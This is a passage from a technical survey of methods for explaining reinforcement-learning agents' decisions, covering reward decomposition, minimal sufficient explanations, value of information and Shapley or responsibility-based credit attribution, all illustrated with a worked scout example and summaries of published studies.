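where r_c is the reward the agent has just received for that component, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. They proved that if the agent stores its values in a table, each component's value converges to the correct one for the optimal policy. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in the grid game a simple network's component values came very close to the exact ones.

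### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

A bar chart with ten components may be too much to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, or MSX. It has a positive part, MSX⁺, which is the smallest set of favourable components that outweighs all the unfavourable ones together. A negative part, MSX⁻, explains why all of MSX⁺ is needed. The procedure is:

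1. Add up the sizes of all the negative contributions. Call the sum d.
2. Take the positive contributions from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds d. These components form MSX⁺.
3. Subtract the smallest contribution in MSX⁺ from that sum. Call the result v.
4. Take the negative contributions from largest to smallest until their total size exceeds v. These components form MSX⁻.

Removing any one reason from MSX⁺ leaves a total of at most v, which the drawbacks in MSX⁻ alone outweigh. If the chosen action is at least as good as the alternative on every component, both sets are empty.

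Suppose the scout's operator adds a third goal, worth 0.4, of obeying a rule that calls for a warning after every alarm. The table gives the contributions for the usual belief of 0.5 and for a town where dangerous buildings are so rare that an alarm raises the belief only to 0.08.

| Belief in danger | Health | Rule | Time | Margin | MSX⁺ | MSX⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +4.5 | +0.4 | −0.9 | 4.0 | Health | Time |
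| 0.08 | +0.72 | +0.4 | −0.9 | 0.22 | Health, rule | Time |

At 0.5, health alone outweighs the time lost, so the explanation leaves out the rule. At 0.08, health is less than the 0.9 lost on time, so the explanation includes both health and the rule. In this second case v is 0.72, which is also less than the time lost.

### Explaining by how often things happen

*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) introduced the idea of a minimal sufficient explanation. It covers planners that can observe the state and have an explicit model, and it builds explanations from *occupancy frequencies*. An occupancy frequency is the expected number of times the agent will be in a certain kind of situation, with later visits discounted if the planner discounts later rewards. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that situation and adding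 up the results gives the value of the policy.

An explanation in this scheme is a list of such terms. The method counts each omitted term as the lowest reward its component could have given. It then adds terms to the list, starting with the one that raises the total most, until the total exceeds the value of every other action.

With only health and time as goals, the scout's worst case is certain harm and certain delay, a total of −11. At p = 0.5, the teammate escapes harm 95% of the time after a warning, which raises the total to −1.5. "Safe" is worth −5, so that one fact is enough to justify the warning. At p = 0.11 it isn't enough, because the total is −1.11 and "safe" is worth −1.10. The explanation then needs a second term, that the teammate spends no time on gear 10% of the time. This is a poor reason for a warning, since the teammate never spends time on gear after "safe". The MSX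 at p = 0.11 needs only health in its positive part, which contributes +0.99 against −0.9 for time. Juozapaitis and colleagues likewise note that the older definition is stricter and gives longer explanations, because it assumes the worst about whatever it leaves out instead of using the agent's own predictions.

Khan and colleagues' explanations were still short in practice. In a system that advises students on courses, one term was enough in 134 starting states and two in the other 48. In a system that prompts people with dementia through washing their hands, no explanation in 382 random states needed more than six of the 19 possible terms. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. An explanation stays the same if the designer adds a constant to all the rewards or multiplies them by a positive number, so a changed explanation is a sign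 that the model itself has changed.

The wording can lose information that the calculation contains. The program uses the phrase "higher than any other action" only when a frequency is at least twice the next highest, a threshold that designers can adjust. The scout's 95% chance of avoiding harm is less than twice the 50% chance after "safe", so the program would call it "as high as any other action".

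*Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) applies expected counts to a robot searching a grid for a hidden target. A person who doubts the robot's route draws another one. The program then computes the expected number of times each plan achieves each goal, with later successes discounted. These are the totals φ that made a policy's value linear in the weights.

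In one case the person, who by then knew where the target was, asked why the robot hadn't gone straight up to a marked cell and then across to the target. On that occasion the person's route would have earned 334, and the robot had earned only 270. The expected counts, averaged over all the places where the target might have been, favour the robot:

| | Robot's policy | Person's route | Weight | Contribution |
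|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting the marked cell | 0.036 | 0.684 | 3 | −1.9 |
| Finding the target | 0.731 | 0.296 | 500 | +217.5 |

The person's route does much better on the marked cell, but with these two plans fixed, that cell's weight would have to rise from 3 to about 336 for the route to be better overall. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the person because the route is a fixed sequence of moves, whereas a human searcher would probably change course after a promising reading. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

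In the second case, the person asks why the robot didn't visit a more valuable cell. It didn't because its battery wouldn't last, but the battery has a weight of 0 in the reward, so it contributes nothing to the margin. Reward decomposition can't show a constraint like this, which affects the choice by limiting what the robot can do.

### Contribution and decision sensitivity

A component can make up most of an action's value without affecting the choice. If the scout expected 50 units for rescuing the hostage whichever declaration it made, that component would be much larger than the others in both totals, but it would contribute nothing to the margin, so changing its weight could not alter the declaration.

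A small contribution can be decisive when the margin is small. For a component with contribution Δ, the weight has to change by a fraction margin/|Δ| to flip the decision. A weight that favours the chosen action has to fall, and it can fall by at most 100%, so it can flip the choice only if its contribution is at least as large as the margin. In the case with three components, the required changes are:

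| Belief in danger | Weight on health | Weight on the rule | Weight on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −89% | Cannot flip | +444% |
| 0.08 | −31% | −55% | +24% |

The rule contributes 0.4 in both rows, but dropping it would change the declaration only in the second row. An MSX gives the reasons for a choice but doesn't show how narrow the result was, so it should come with the margin.

These percentages assume that the agent's later behaviour stays the same. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that component values describe only the policy the agent has learned, not what would happen if it learned a new policy for new weights. For example, at p = 0.05, the scout that must go to its teammate before speaking scans first, which is better for health than going and saying "safe" but worse for time. Lowering the weight on time strengthens the case for scanning over saying "safe", but if that weight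 fell below about 3% of the weight on health, the scout would do best to go at once and give a warning.

### Influence on continuous actions

A robot that sets motor forces has infinitely many alternatives, and there may be no obvious contrast action. For such agents, MacGlashan and colleagues define the *influence* of a component by how much the best action would change without it. Computing this exactly would mean training a new agent for every component, so they use the slope of the expected value instead:

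Iᵢ = λ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

Here Q₋ᵢ is the expected value without component i, and ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the action, which is the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the value fastest. The bars stand for the length of the difference, and λ is a step size. A component's *fractional influence* is its influence divided by the sum of all the components' influences.

Since Q minus Q₋ᵢ is wᵢQᵢ, the formula measures how steeply the component's weighted value changes around the chosen action. It therefore correctly assigns little influence to a component that is large but nearly the same for all nearby actions.

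However, the slope can be a poor substitute for the original definition. Suppose a robot chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, where safety is worth −9x² and time is worth −(1 − x)². The best speed is 0.1. It would be 1 without the safety component and 0 without the time component, so removing safety changes the speed nine times as much as removing time. But the slopes at 0.1 are −1.8 and +1.8, so the two components have the same influence when measured by slope. This is true of any two components when the agent is at its best action and that action isn't at the limit of its range, because the slopes then have to cancel.

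The metric still gave useful results on harder problems, with more components and agents that were still learning. One was a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course. For most of a run, forward progress influenced its movements more than the penalty for falling did. The penalty had more influence when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it stood still, blocked by an obstacle. In a simulated moon lander, the penalty for crashing strongly influenced the agent early in training, but less so later. The reward for landing had little influence at first, and several components never had much.

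MacGlashan and colleagues also used the component values to find and fix faults:

- The lander's predictions of its landing reward went flat just after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before paying that reward, and nothing the lander could observe changed in the meantime. They added an input for how long it had been still. Over the last 25 steps, the correlation between predicted and actual landing reward rose from 0.52 to 0.996.
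- The lander sometimes gave the crash penalty a positive value, which is impossible. Limiting the predictions to zero or below made them easier to interpret but didn't improve the landings. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found the same kind of error in their HRA lander and traced it to the optimiser that adjusts the network.
- Early in training, the penalty for falling had so much influence on the walking robot that it tended to stand still. Starting that penalty's weight near zero and raising it gradually led to more forward progress early on.

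An analyst who saw only the total value would have had trouble finding any of these faults. But learning many values is harder than learning one. A simple version of the method performed worse than the standard algorithm, and the version that matched it ran at about a seventh of the speed in one test.

### When a different split gives a different answer

Designers often add *shaping rewards* for intermediate progress to make learning easier. In the moon lander, the craft earns them for staying upright, slowing down and approaching the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that these rewards almost entirely governed their agents' choices. Near the landing site, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted of speed and distance from the pad, and the penalty for crashing had little influence. MacGlashan and colleagues also found that shaping rewards kept a large influence, and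 suggested that the lander might rely on them too much.

Part of this has a less worrying explanation. Component values measure the expected rewards when the agent takes one action and then returns to its usual policy. A skilled pilot can recover from one badly timed thrust, so the chance of a crash may be almost the same with or without it, even if the speed reward exists to prevent crashes.

The same reward can also be split in ways that change the explanation without changing any choice. The scout's margin stays at 3.6 in each of these cases:

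| Way of splitting the reward | Contributions |
|---|---|
| Health and time | +4.5, −0.9 |
| Gains and losses | 0, +3.6 |
| Six organs and time | +0.75 six times, −0.9 |
| A bonus for wearing gear, health and time | +1.8, +2.7, −0.9 |

The split in the second row is purely technical. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a learning algorithm that separates positive from negative rewards because it has to take logarithms. All the scout's rewards are losses, so this split puts the whole margin into one component and we learn nothing about the scout's goals. In the third row, the designer divides health equally among six organs, and the largest bar is now time, which counts against the warning. In the last row, the designer gives a bonus of 2 units when the teammate puts on gear and subtracts them from the health score after the search.

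Correlated components cause a related problem. Their contributions still add up exactly, but a chart of separate bars suggests that the agent could improve one without affecting the others. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a controller for four connected water tanks, where two pumps have to keep the lower two tanks at set levels. A language model rewrote the controller's reward code to return each component separately, and a simulation predicted each component over time. At one point, the controller briefly moved the first tank's level in the wrong direction. Reversing its action fixed this immediately but moved the second tank's level further in the wrong direction and made overall control worse. Someone who looked only at the first tank's component would have preferred the reversed action. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations qualitatively and only on this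 system, so their work demonstrates the method but doesn't show how often such explanations are right.

Correlations can also distort the component values as an agent learns them. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, uses a table of which actions can affect which reward terms. It leaves the irrelevant actions out of each term's value estimate so that chance correlations with them can't distort it. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) bounds the loss from treating each reward component independently when training a model that handles images and text. The loss is small when the components are nearly uncorrelated, when there are few of them, or when the algorithm compares many sampled answers at once. This result is about training, so a small loss doesn't guarantee that a chart of the components will be informative.

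Some splits are better than others, which is one reply to the objection that splits are arbitrary. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) notes that many splits add up to the right reward but give no new information about the environment. It proposes that an agent should be able to obtain each component independently of the others, and that no component should be trivial. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) restates the first condition as a formula. The formula measures how much of component i an agent collects when it pursues only component j, and this amount is low in a good split.

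Health and time do well by this standard, because a scout that cared only about health would always give a warning and one that cared only about time never would. The six organs do badly, because a warning that protects the lungs also protects the eyes. Splitting the margin into gains and losses fails the second test, because the scout has no gains. But these tests can't settle every case. The two water levels are both real goals, and the operators want to know about each even though the pumps can't control them independently.

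Recent learning methods often split the reward by subgoal instead of by type of cost. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) proves that the value of a set of goals is the sum of one value per goal, where each goal counts only until the agent reaches it. *VaDar* (2026) also learns one value per subgoal, but combines them with weights that depend on which subgoals the agent has completed. Both methods use the split to help the agent learn. The split could also help answer questions such as why the scout went to one building before another, but it wouldn't show how the robot trades its teammate's health against time.

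The most useful split therefore depends on what someone might change or dispute. The scout's operator can set the weights on health and time, so she needs to see those two separately. A doctor preparing to treat the teammate might want health split into the six organs, even though a single warning protects them all.

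## Which observations mattered: removing evidence and pricing information

The scout's goals alone don't explain its warning. With the same weights on health and time, it would have called the building safe if it hadn't heard the alarm. To judge how much a piece of evidence mattered, we can ask whether the agent would have chosen differently without it. If the agent doesn't have the evidence yet, we can ask what it would gain by learning it before choosing.

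### Taking an observation away

To test whether a past observation mattered, we delete it from the agent's history, recompute the belief and check whether the best action changes. Without the alarm, the scout's belief in danger is 5% instead of 50%. At 5%, "safe" has an expected value of −0.5 and "dangerous" has −0.95, so without the alarm the scout would have declared "safe" instead of "dangerous".

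The alarm improved the scout's choice by 3.6 units. At the scout's present belief of 50%, the warning is worth −1.4, while the declaration it would have made without the alarm is worth −5.

This test takes little computation with the decision circuits of Bhattacharjya and Shachter. Each possible value of a variable has an *evidence indicator*, an input set to 0 when an observation has ruled that value out and to 1 otherwise. To withdraw an observation, an analyst sets that variable's indicators back to 1 and runs the circuit again.

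Removing an observation and reversing it can have different effects on a decision. In a town where 20% of buildings are dangerous, an alarm raises the scout's belief that a building is dangerous to 83%. Without a scan, the belief would stay at 20%, above the critical point of 10%, so the scout would still give its warning. If the scout had scanned and heard no alarm, the belief would have dropped to 1.3% and the scout would have said "safe". The alarm therefore changed the decision compared with a silent scan but not compared with no scan, so an explanation should specify which comparison it makes.

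Reversing a reading can also change which later readings the agent would have collected. If the scout can scan again for a penalty of 0.1, it does so after an alarm but not after silence, so changing the alarm to silence should also remove the second reading. When several observations are each enough to justify the choice, removing them one at a time makes each look irrelevant. The next section addresses this problem.

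### Pricing an observation before it arrives

The *value of information* is the expected value of choosing after learning something, minus the expected value of choosing now. Before it scans, the scout would say "safe", which is worth −0.5. If it scans, it will hear an alarm 9.5% of the time and give a warning worth −1.4. The rest of the time it will hear nothing and say "safe", which is then worth −0.028. On average, this comes to

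0.095 × (−1.4) + 0.905 × (−0.028) = −0.158

The reading is worth 0.5 − 0.158, or about 0.34 units, so the scout should be willing to spend up to that much time on it.

The backward-looking test gives the same figure. An alarm improves the choice by 3.6 units and has a 9.5% chance of sounding, so the sensor is worth 9.5% of 3.6, or 0.34. Silence adds nothing, because the scout would have said "safe" without the sensor. In the town with more dangerous buildings, silence changes the choice, and the sensor is worth 0.60. A sensor can therefore be valuable even if the reading it gave made no difference to the choice.

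After the alarm, the belief is at 50%, and the scout could still learn more. The table shows what each piece of information would be worth, first with only the two declarations available and then with a third option, barring the door, which has a fixed value of −2.

| The scout learns | Two declarations | Door option added |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the building is dangerous | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Whether the teammate would heed a warning | 0 | 0.30 |
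| Both | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| A second sensor reading | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Certainty about the danger is worth 0.45 because the building is harmless half the time, and the scout then avoids an expected loss of 0.9 on needless gear. Certainty about the teammate is worth nothing when there are only two declarations, because it could not change the choice between them. With the door option, the scout could bar the door whenever it learned that the teammate would ignore it, which would save 3 units one time in ten.

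The second reading is worth 0.225, half the value of certainty. Subtracting the scan's cost of 0.1 leaves 0.125, which matches scanning's advantage over an immediate warning in the earlier lookahead calculation. At the limits of the scanning region, beliefs of 1.9% and 60%, a reading's value equals its cost.

Imperfect information about a variable can't be worth more than perfect information about it, so the value of perfect information is a useful first check on whether a source is worth its price. The online textbook ArtInt describes a relay that would let an agent hear a fire alarm directly instead of inferring it from people leaving the building. If perfect information about the alarm is worth less than the relay costs, there is no need to study the relay further.

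Certainty about danger is worth the most, 0.81 units, when the scout's belief is 10%. Its two declarations then tie in expected value, but which one is right depends entirely on what is inside. A tie doesn't always make information valuable. Lecture notes from Kutztown University's *Rational Decisions* distinguish choices that are close because little is at stake from choices that are close because large gains and losses balance. Their example of the second kind is a buyer facing two blocks of land, exactly one of which has oil. Each block costs half of what the oil is worth, so buying either one blindly has an expected profit of zero. An accurate survey of one block is worth half the value of the oil, because the buyer can then always choose the block with oil.

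### "How likely and with what effect?"

The same calculation works for the numbers in the scout's model as well as for the state of the world. Felli and Hazen proposed it in 1998 as a replacement for the usual sensitivity measures. Their 1999 article groups those measures by what they capture: how far an input is from its threshold, how much the payoff varies, or how likely the decision is to change. They argue that the real question is "How likely and with what effect?" The value of perfect information covers both parts, because it equals the probability that the choice would change multiplied by the average gain when it does. The distance to the threshold still matters because it affects how likely a change is.

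Two made-up uncertainties show how the rankings can differ. The harm from entering a dangerous building without gear still averages 10 units, but it varies because the chemical may be mild. The time spent on gear still averages 1, but it varies because the gear may jam.

| | Harm without gear | Time spent on gear |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values | 1.8 (20%) or 12.05 (80%) | 0.5 (96%) or 13 (4%) |
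| Choice flips at | 2, an 80% fall | 5, a 400% rise |
| Probability of a flip | 20% | 4% |
| Gain when it flips | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| Value of information | 0.018 | 0.288 |

Learning the time spent on gear is worth 16 times as much as learning the harm, even though the harm is closer to its threshold in percentage terms and five times as likely to change the choice. This is because a warning given when the gear jams is a serious mistake, while a warning about a mild chemical is almost harmless.

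Felli and Hazen tested their measure on a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment was surgery followed by radiation, worth 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. Using conventional methods, the original analysts had judged this choice sensitive to five inputs. Felli and Hazen gave the inputs probability distributions based on the analysts' stated ranges and simulated the value of learning each one. Learning any one of the five was worth no more than 1.2% of the 108 weeks. Learning all the uncertain inputs at once was worth about six weeks, or 5.6%.

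The most valuable single input was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which the original analysts had not flagged. This is only partly a failure of thresholds, because that input doesn't appear among the ones they varied. The five apparent false alarms are better evidence against conventional measures, but they depend on the distributions Felli and Hazen chose and on how many weeks count as important. Felli and Hazen let the decision-maker judge how many weeks matter.

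### The link to variance

The general formula appears in MOGP Emulator's *Definition of Term*, a manual page on what it calls decision-based sensitivity analysis:

Vᵢ = E[U*ᵢ(Xᵢ)] − U*

U* is the expected value of the best action given current uncertainty. U*ᵢ(xᵢ) is the expected value of the best action once the agent knows that input i equals xᵢ. Since the agent doesn't yet know which value it will learn, the formula averages over the possible values of Xᵢ.

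The most common measures of sensitivity under uncertainty use variance instead. They are a special case of this formula, as Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, derive. Suppose the only decision is to estimate an unknown quantity Y, and the penalty is the square of the error. The best estimate is the mean, and its expected penalty is the variance of Y. After learning Xᵢ, the agent expects to pay only the variance that remains, so the information is worth

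Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | Xᵢ)] = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ])

Dividing this by Var(Y) gives the *first-order Sobol' index*, the share of the variance that Xᵢ explains by itself.

An index designed for estimating an outcome can be misleading when used to make a choice. If the scout gives its warning at p = 0.5, the teammate's response explains 37% of the variance in the outcome and the presence of danger explains 6%, so someone predicting the result of the warning should ask about the teammate first. But the scout has to choose between the two declarations, and it gains 0.45 from learning about the danger and nothing from learning about the teammate.

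In Straub and colleagues' example, three protection systems cost €13, €15 and €17 million, and the €15 million system is the best choice without further information. Learning its exact strength would be worth €81,000, but learning the strength of the €13 million system would be worth €459,000, the most of any unknown, because the analyst could switch to it and save money if it proved strong enough. Learning the typical load on the system is about as likely to change the choice (37%, against 36% for the €13 million system's strength), but is worth only €336,000.

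They also separate uncertainty that research could reduce from uncertainty that it could not. Knowing the highest load that will occur would be worth €1.88 million, twice as much as perfect knowledge of everything else, but that load depends on chance and no study can determine it in advance. They therefore recommend comparing each input with the value of removing only the reducible uncertainty, which is €0.92 million here.

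### What the measure requires

Finding a critical point requires only the model, but calculating the value of information also requires a probability for each value an input might take. The result can depend heavily on unlikely values, whose probabilities are hard to estimate. For instance, halving the chance of a jam halves the value of learning about the gear to 0.144 but leaves the threshold at 5. The July 2026 paper *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* extends the measure to decision-makers who have a set of probability distributions instead of one. If the scout knew only that p was between 0.3 and 0.7, learning for certain whether there was danger would be worth between 0.27 and 0.63.

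The values of separate inputs also don't add up to the value of learning them together. With 5% of buildings dangerous, one reading is worth 0.34, but two are worth only 0.36, because the second mostly repeats the first. In a town where only 0.5% are dangerous, a single reading is worthless, since an alarm would raise the belief to only 8.7%, too little to change the decision. Two alarms would raise it to 64%, so the pair is worth 0.034. An analyst who valued readings one at a time would wrongly conclude that the sensor was useless there.

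The values of separate pieces of information do add up when each is calculated given what the agent has already learned. With the door option, learning about the danger is worth 0.45, and then learning about the teammate is worth another 0.40. In the opposite order, learning about the teammate is worth 0.30 and then learning about the danger is worth 0.55. Both orders total 0.85, but the order affects how much of that total is credited to each piece of information.

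Computation used to be another obstacle, because the direct method solves the decision again for every value an input could take. Straub and colleagues instead reuse one large simulation that has already drawn random inputs and computed each action's value. They fit a smooth curve of each action's value against the input of interest, then compare the curves to find the best action at each value of that input. This needs no further model runs, though fitting becomes harder for large groups of inputs. The University of Sheffield's *SAVI* (2014), an online tool for health economists, uses existing simulation results to compute the value of information about single inputs and groups of inputs in seconds.

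### Explaining an agent by what it doesn't know

An agent that acts over many steps may do some things to reach its goals and others to reduce its uncertainty. Mahmud, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behavior of POMDP-based Agents Through the Impact of Counterfactual Information*, use the value of information to tell these apart. They imagine a mirror world, identical to the real one except that the agent can see certain hidden features perfectly. The agent spends some time there and then returns. Their first measure is the resulting gain:

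VoI(b, F, K) = E[V_F(b, K)] − V(b)

Here b is the agent's belief, F is the set of revealed features and K is the number of steps for which the agent sees them. V is the agent's usual expected value, V_F is its expected value with the extra information, and the average is over the states it considers possible. For the scout's single declaration, revealing the danger for one step gives the 0.45 computed above.

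The result depends on what the agent knows about its stay in the mirror world. In the first of three versions, it stays exactly K steps and plans for that. In the second, it also adapts its plan, but it has a fixed probability of returning after each step. In the third, it stays K steps but keeps its original policy and acts on better beliefs. This version takes the least computation.

One of their driving examples shows why the duration of an observation matters. A car at a crossing can take a direct route or a safer turn, but it can't reliably see oncoming traffic. If it can see the traffic for one step, it waits less before turning. If it can reliably see the traffic for several steps, it sometimes takes the direct route, because it no longer risks getting stuck in the intersection unable to see what is coming.

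The second measure, *influence of information*, is how much less likely the agent's observed behaviour would have been if it had known the hidden features. It is the log probability of each action under the original policy minus its log probability with the information, summed over the steps and averaged over the possible states. A high score suggests that the agent was seeking information. An agent that always picks the best action would give every other action a probability of zero, whose logarithm is undefined, so Mahmud and colleagues assign those actions a small total probability ε.

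With ε at 2% and three available actions, a scout that scans at p = 0.5 scores 6.6 bits, because it would never scan if it knew what was inside. A scout that warns immediately at p = 0.7 scores 2.0 bits, because there is a 30% chance that it would have said "safe" if it had known the truth. The scan scores higher, but a positive score doesn't prove that an action was meant to gather information. The scores also depend on ε.

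The *Shapley value* divides the credit among features by averaging what each feature adds over every order in which the agent could learn them. In the scout's case with the door, danger receives 0.50 (the average of 0.45 and 0.55) and the teammate's response receives 0.35.

For small models, the algorithm adds a feature that tracks how long the extra information will last, and includes the revealed features in the agent's observations. It solves this enlarged POMDP in advance for every set of features, so explanations are quick to compute while the agent is running. For larger problems, it trains one neural network to estimate the values for all the sets. Each training episode starts from a situation the original agent reached and reveals a random set of features. Extra penalties keep the network close to the original agent when nothing is revealed.

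Mahmud and colleagues tested the method on four driving models with between 12 and 36 states:

- The value of information at the start of a drive was a fair guide to which features would influence the car's later behaviour. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.42 to 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings.
- The three versions did not always agree. For the model of a pedestrian near an intersection, the value rankings from the first and third versions had a correlation of only 0.19.
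- With the penalty for departing from the original agent's values, the neural network matched that agent's actions 91% to 99% of the time, compared with 88% to 97% without it. Its explanations varied more from one training run to another than those from the exact models, so they suggest using several networks together.

They also installed the method in a real autonomous car that runs about 20 POMDPs, and it produced ten explanations per second for each. The developers' screen shows a question mark over each feature, and the mark is more opaque when information about that feature is worth more. On one test drive, the car stopped at a red light and no question mark appeared, because the car was sure of the light's colour. When the light turned green, a bright question mark appeared over it and the car stayed still for a moment, because it wasn't yet sure that the light had changed. The display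 helps developers find faults, such as a feature that should matter but never gets a visible question mark. Mahmud and colleagues left user studies for later, so the case shows that the method runs in real time but not that it improves anyone's understanding.

### Deciding when to ask

The same quantity can guide an agent's behaviour as well as explain it. An assistant that receives an ambiguous request can act on its best guess or ask a clarifying question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that makes this choice by comparing expected values. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The method then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, updates the weights and estimates how good the assistant's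 best action would be after each answer. The assistant asks only if the expected improvement over acting now outweighs the burden of asking and answering.

A common alternative is to ask the question that reduces uncertainty most. Learning whether its teammate will listen would remove 0.47 bits of the scout's uncertainty, but when the scout has only the two declarations, it shouldn't spend any time finding out. On ambiguous factual questions, where the assistant's first answer was final, a version of REVOIR that sought to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality to standard REVOIR's. With GPT-5.4-mini, that version and a related method asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions as standard REVOIR.

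The second test used cooking tasks in a simulated household, where the user had unstated preferences, such as avoiding dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR.

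The value of a question also depends on what happens after a wrong guess. When users could correct the assistant's answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, because a correction supplies much of the same information. In a comparison using a small language model, the other methods asked more. More time to think didn't make reasoning models better at judging when to ask. Above a low level of reasoning effort, they asked very few questions.

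Language models simulated all these users, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call tests with real people an important next step. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions whose answers are useful only together, just as the scout in the safest town would see no value in a first reading unless it also considered a second.

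## When inputs act together, and when the agent's values are learned

Suppose the scout carries a second chemical sensor, as good as the first and with independent errors, and both sound an alarm. One alarm raises the scout's belief in danger from 5% to 50%, and two raise it to 95%. If we delete either alarm, the belief falls to 50%, which is above the critical point of 10%, so the scout still gives its warning. If we delete both, the scout says "safe". A test that removes one observation at a time would therefore give each alarm a score of zero, even though the two alarms are the scout's only reason to warn.

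Each alarm adds 45 percentage points to the belief and 4.05 to the margin, whichever comes first. With no alarm, the warning is 0.45 behind, so either alarm alone is more than enough to put the warning ahead. The second alarm is therefore redundant for the choice, though it still raises the belief.

In the town where only 0.5% of buildings are dangerous, the scout needs both alarms before it warns. Removing either alarm changes the choice, so one-at-a-time removal errs in the other direction by giving each alarm full credit for the same decision.

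### Two ways to share the credit

The *Shapley value*, which the last section used to divide the value of information, averages what an input adds over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive. In the usual town, whichever alarm comes first changes the choice and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament where two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties have a majority, so each party's Shapley value is one third.

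Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The scores add up to the total effect, inputs that always add the same amount get the same score, an input that never adds anything gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two problems are the same weighted sum of their scores.

An input's *causal responsibility* for a choice is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before changing this one would alter the choice. Those other changes must leave the choice as it was. In the usual town k is 1, because removing one alarm makes the choice depend on the other.

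| | 5% of buildings dangerous | 0.5% of buildings dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after no alarm, one, two | 5%, 50%, 95% | 0.5%, 8.7%, 64% |
| Effect of removing one alarm | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each alarm | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility of each alarm | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley value is the same in both towns, so it doesn't show whether either alarm alone would have been enough or the scout needed both. Responsibility scores distinguish these cases, but they don't add up to a fixed total.

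*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Goldman and colleagues, 2022) applies responsibility to agents that plan in Markov decision processes. Its algorithm, MeanRESP, first changes one feature to each of the other values it could take. If the action stays the same, the algorithm also changes one other feature, then two, and so on, using only changes to the other features that don't alter the action by themselves. The score is the share of the original feature's values that alter the action, averaged over all the settings tried and divided by one plus the number of other features changed.

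If each of the scout's readings can be either an alarm or missing, each alarm scores 1/8 in the usual town and 1/2 in the safer one. MeanRESP also scores sets of features, and in the usual town the pair of alarms scores 1/4, twice as much as either alone.

The same approach works for rewards. In one example, a robot turns left at a junction on its way to one of several goals, and the rewards at goals 1 and 3 both cause the turn, with scores of 0.30 and 0.55. If the reward for a repair is changed from −1 to 2, the robot still turns left, but the reward at goal 1 is no longer a cause. The robot now plans to collect the repair reward over and over and will never reach goal 1. Nashed and colleagues present this as a way to spot a badly specified objective. But the method can't rank a state feature against a reward, because it builds separate causal models for the two.

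*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends responsibility attribution to teams whose members act on separate observations. Its measure takes into account each agent's power over the outcome and the agent's ability to manipulate its own share of the responsibility. In the experiments, the algorithm found causes by exhaustive search, which is practical only for small problems.

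### What takes the place of a missing input?

All these scores depend on what the agent would have done without an input, which can be defined in several ways. When both of the scout's sensors report, the scout warns only if both sound, because an alarm and a silence cancel out and leave the belief at 5%. The table shows how likely the scout is to warn in the usual town when the second sensor has sounded and we remove the first alarm.

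| What replaces the first alarm | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the scout recomputes its belief | 100% |
| A reading typical of buildings where the second sensor sounds | 50% |
| A reading typical of all buildings | 9.5% |
| Silence | 0% |

So the first alarm can look irrelevant, decisive or anything in between. MeanRESP replaces an input's value with other possible values. Unless "missing" is one of them, it compares the alarm with silence, so each alarm counts as pivotal by itself.

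Recomputing the belief is the natural choice for an agent that has one, but a trained neural network usually expects a complete set of inputs. Beechey and colleagues consider training a new agent without the feature, but that agent would solve a different problem and might behave differently. They also consider a placeholder for missing values, which the original agent never learned to interpret. They choose a *conditional average*, which averages the agent's action probabilities over the states it visits that share the known features, as in the second row of the table.

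The drawback is that an input can get credit even if the agent never uses it. In their example, a car follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. At one junction the sign points right and gives 10 miles, and at the next it points left and gives 2 miles. Either the direction or the distance identifies the junction, so the conditional average gives each a Shapley value of 0.25 for the right turn. The distance would still get 0.25 if the car read only the direction.

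A *marginal average*, as in the third row, draws the missing values without regard to the known ones. It gives the unused distance a score of zero, but it also combines parts of different signs, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. The car never encounters such a sign, so we can't say what its response to one would mean.

Suppose the scout's display also shows the number of alarms. Changing one alarm to silence while leaving the number at 2 creates a reading that no building could produce. A scout that used Bayes' rule would give this reading probability zero under every hypothesis, so it would have no belief to act on. A neural network would still produce an answer, even though it was never trained on such readings.

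### Gradients and perturbations

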